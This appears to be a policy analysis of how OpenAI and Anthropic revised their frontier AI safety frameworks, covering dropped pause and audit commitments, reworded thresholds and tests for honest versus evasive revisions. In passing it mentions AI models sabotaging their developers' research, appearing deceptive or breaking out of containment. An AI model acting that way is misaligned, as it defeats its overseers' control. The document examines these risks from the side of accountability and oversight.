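OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would now track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects. A model could therefore become far better at manipulating people without triggering any duty under the framework.

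The conditions attached to the clause on rivals' releases make it less of a loophole. AI Lab Watch thought the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but did not trust the company to stay ahead of the rival. The clause is still a problem for an assessor, because whether OpenAI must meet its own standard now depends partly on what another company does.

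AI Lab Watch also noticed that OpenAI had dropped a promise in its first framework to have qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations. Under version 2, outsiders review a model only if OpenAI thinks its release warrants it. AI Lab Watch called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, in its view, OpenAI had ignored the old promise. If that is right, the revision ended an ongoing breach without changing what OpenAI did.

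Other parts of the revision improved the framework. OpenAI added protection against misaligned models used inside the company and replaced its flawed method of testing safeguards. An assessor who recorded only the deletions would misrepresent the revision.

### Did Anthropic make CB-2 harder to reach?

Under version 3.0, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to obtain and use weapons that cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to be able to replace expertise that only a small number of world-leading specialists have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May wording, suggests that "a small number" might mean hundreds. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.

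Anthropic changed the test so that significant help from a model is no longer enough to reach the threshold, but the weapon it helps with can now be less destructive.

The revision changed what Anthropic had to argue to place Mythos 5 below the threshold. Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic said that an unprotected version of the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to meeting the old requirement for help. Under the old wording, Anthropic would therefore have had to argue mainly that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19. Under the new wording, it could argue that the model was no substitute for a leading scientist. Anthropic did not publish an assessment against the old wording, so it is unclear whether that wording would have led to a different decision.

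Anthropic had less to gain from this change than the timing suggests. Its own planned response to CB-2 is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4, and it restricted Mythos 5's help with dangerous biology anyway. In February, it had already removed the standard for models above ASL-3, the part of the old policy that could have been very burdensome.

### A threshold met after the duty had changed

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress several times. In 2024, it set the threshold at a year in which the effective computing power behind the world's best model grew as much as it would in two average years between 2018 and 2024. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 1,000-fold (roughly 35²) in one year. In February 2026, it changed the test to whether a model could compress two years of such progress into one.

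In April, Anthropic ruled out the interpretation that AI only has to double researchers' productivity. That would be easier than doubling progress, because research also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress.

The July revision is harder to classify. Suppose progress would slow to half its usual pace without AI, but AI doubles it back to that pace. A reader could have counted this as a crossing under the February wording, but Anthropic doesn't count it under version 3.4, because a steady trend might just be continuing. For a crossing, total progress must now double, or Anthropic must expect it to, compared with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended pace it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the doubling.

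Anthropic sensibly chose this wording to detect a self-reinforcing process. But a company that relies on AI for half of its progress also relies on that AI not to sabotage its work, even if total progress is steady. The July revision also made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because Anthropic can now declare it met based on what it expects, as it could under the 2024 wording, without waiting for a single model to show the ability.

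Anthropic used that provision four months later. In an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction.

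This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold so that it would never apply, because the company could have cited the uncertainty instead. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic was under pressure to be open. METR's Ajeya Cotra had said publicly that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding important risks.

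By the time Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, meeting it required much less of the company. Its old policy had committed it to stronger safeguards at higher thresholds and implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic removed that commitment 259 days before the announcement. Under version 3.4, its own plan for this threshold consists mainly of goals from its Roadmap and externally reviewed Risk Reports. Security against most state-backed thieves is only a recommendation.

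Anthropic chose to slow down in November. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reported that Amodei would extend the six-week delay to its next model if he was not satisfied with progress, and planned to move more than 100 further employees to safety and security work. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it. It can't show whether Anthropic would have kept the old rule, which would have left it less freedom to decide when to resume.

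### Applying the old text to a new model

An assessor can partly recover a lost test by applying the old commitment to what happened later. The method takes five steps:

1. Copy the old threshold, the required safeguards and the rule for unclear cases.
2. Choose a model that the developer built after the change.
3. Ask whether that model reached the old threshold.
4. Ask separately whether the developer could have ruled this out, if the old text required it to.
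5. Compare what the old text required with what the developer did.

For example, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating a junior researcher's job. The old policy required Anthropic to rule out that a model had reached the threshold or act as though it had. Shortly before dropping the threshold, Anthropic had only narrowly ruled this out for Claude Opus 4.6.

The best later evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings.

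The share of all research that Claude led does not show whether it could do a whole junior job. Suppose, for illustration, that junior researchers do 30% of Anthropic's research. Claude then led about 87% of junior research if all the work it led was junior, but only 26% if its share was the same at every level. Neither figure is full automation, and work that Claude leads under supervision may still need people for the parts it can't do.

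Other evidence doesn't settle whether the models had reached AI R&D-4 either. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Junior researchers don't usually make those contributions either, so this doesn't show that the models were below AI R&D-4. The November determination doesn't prove that a model had reached AI R&D-4, because AI could double the pace of progress by making senior researchers faster without replacing any junior ones.

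Nobody has shown that a Claude model reached the old threshold in 2026, but Anthropic probably could not have ruled it out by August. It had struggled to do so in February, when Claude led less than a twenty-sixth as much of its research as in August. Under the old rule, being unable to rule it out would have been enough to trigger the required safeguards.

Anthropic already had one of the two safeguards for AI R&D-4, ASL-3 security. The other was a written case about misalignment, and Anthropic's Risk Reports have since covered much of the same ground. The practical loss was therefore modest, although GovAI pointed out that Anthropic no longer commits to making that case and only recommends that developers make a "strong argument". The same method gives a more worrying result for the higher research threshold, because Anthropic has said that it met the current version of that threshold,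 and the old safeguards would have been much harder to provide.

The method works only with commitments that a developer actually made. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what people would have promised in 2020 and acting as if they had promised it. Its imagined promise is to pause once models appear deceptive or break out of containment in a toy example. This is a useful check on whether people have gradually become used to danger, but it can't show that a developer broke its word, because the writer invented the promise already knowing what AI would do.

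### The case for revising

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that safety depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to study the best models and influence policy. The world might then be less safe than if that company had carried on. On this view, a duty to pause makes sense only if competitors share it.

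Anthropic kept part of the idea. It promised to delay development if it had a clear lead in highly capable models and could not make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks. It also promised that if it had strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risks of such models, it would match their overall protection, delaying development if necessary. In version 3.1, it added that it could still pause in other circumstances.

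These conditional promises will be hard to trigger because Anthropic rarely has clear evidence about what its rivals will soon develop, and it needs that evidence for all of them. As GovAI put it, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same, or if it is well ahead.

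Anthropic changed its policy even though it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The old policy already had an exception that might have covered that situation. GovAI reasonably objected that the exception rewarded Anthropic for playing down its own risk, but Anthropic could have tried to fix this by letting an outsider judge how much risk its models added.

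The defence that a developer changed a commitment because it had learned more is stronger for some changes than for others. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected and that lists of specific controls could become outdated. A critic of its 2024 rewrite came to agree about the lists. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, its author first objected that Anthropic had replaced specific security measures with general aims, but later decided that committing to particular measures would waste resources, because nobody yet knew which ones would matter most. The author added that a strong version of the general approach would need outside auditors.

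Better knowledge explains why Anthropic would reword a threshold or replace a list of controls. It is a weaker explanation for reducing what a company must do once a model reaches the threshold, because that decision depends on cost and competition.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors did. This is a firmer commitment than in 2025, when it left itself free to remove them. But it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without explaining why. GovAI suggested that Anthropic may no longer have thought these weapons likely to cause a catastrophe.

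GovAI's authors, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new policy at first and became more positive after studying it. They considered three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept its commitment and actually paused, falling behind its competitors.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came.
- It could have dropped the commitment, explained why and offered more transparency.

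They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that a company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the old promise was giving the public false reassurance.

GovAI still worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. It also thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises of its own, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. So being candid that one promise was unrealistic does not justify replacing it with so few firm ones.

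Anthropic was not entirely candid about its old promise while the promise was in force. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but that people could easily get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", that is, giving up the freedom to change course. GovAI criticized Anthropic for not correcting that impression, which had earned the company trust.

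Openly revising a commitment is also some evidence that the company took the old text seriously. A company that never meant to follow a rule has little reason to repeal it, since repeal attracts attention. Anthropic took version 3.0 through its board, published its reasons and accepted heavy criticism. The simplest explanation is that its leaders expected the old text to constrain them. By contrast, if AI Lab Watch is right, OpenAI had ignored its audit promise long before removing it.

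This argument supports the claim that Anthropic takes its current text seriously, but not that it will keep a promise once doing so becomes very burdensome, because the expected burden led it to revise the text. If every developer regularly repealed commitments, repeal would also become less embarrassing and would no longer show that the text had mattered.

### The European Union's deficit rules

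Governments have faced the same problem with their own rules. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, member states were to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and euro countries that did not correct a breach could eventually be fined. Germany had been the pact's leading advocate, but by 2003 both Germany and France had exceeded the limit and faced the next stage of enforcement. That November, the finance ministers voted not to take that step and put enforcement on hold. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, and in 2005 the governments revised the rules. They kept the 3% limit but allowed more reasons for exceeding it and more time to correct a breach.

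The economic case for revision was serious, since cutting spending in a weak economy can make matters worse. But two of the most powerful members also wanted relief, which was an obvious political motive. Whichever reason was the real one, the published deficits and the ministers' vote showed outsiders that the rules would be relaxed for large countries.

The deficit rule used a number that statisticians could calculate, and the governments changed the rule after the breach. An AI developer, however, can change its commitment while it alone knows how close its models are to the threshold, so there may never be an equivalent of the 2003 vote.

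### Signs of learning and signs of evasion

An honest revision and an evasive one can have the same wording, so the best way to tell them apart is to find out what the developer knew when it made the change. A company that rewrites a threshold before testing a model can't be reacting to that model's results. Anthropic probably knew a good deal about Mythos 5 two weeks before its release, but it has not said when it drafted the new CB-2 wording or what results it had by then. Publishing this information would settle much of the doubt.

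The stated reason for a change should also make sense even if no model is near the threshold. Anthropic's explanation of the July change meets this standard because it describes a specific case that the old wording handled badly, and readers can dispute that explanation. Anthropic said it reworded CB-2 so that the new version would better track the threat, but that reason could justify almost any change.

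It helps if a developer's revisions tighten some commitments as well as loosening others. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews and promised to disclose redactions. It also narrowed its promise to share the unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. But the number of changes in each direction matters less than how demanding each duty is, because a developer could add several easy reporting duties and remove one demanding duty to stop.

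A developer that revises a commitment because it has learned something should be willing to show what the revision changes. For the first model after the revision, it could publish its decision under both the old and the new wording. If the decisions agree, the revision did not help the developer avoid a trigger. If they differ, readers can judge whether the new wording is better. Anthropic could still do this for Mythos 5 and CB-2.

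Finally, an assessor can watch whether the new text ever burdens the developer. The revised threshold for automated research did at least lead to an unwelcome announcement in November, but what happens next may be more informative. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models. An assessor should compare that update with version 3.4, because Anthropic would be changing a commitment whose condition it says it has already met.
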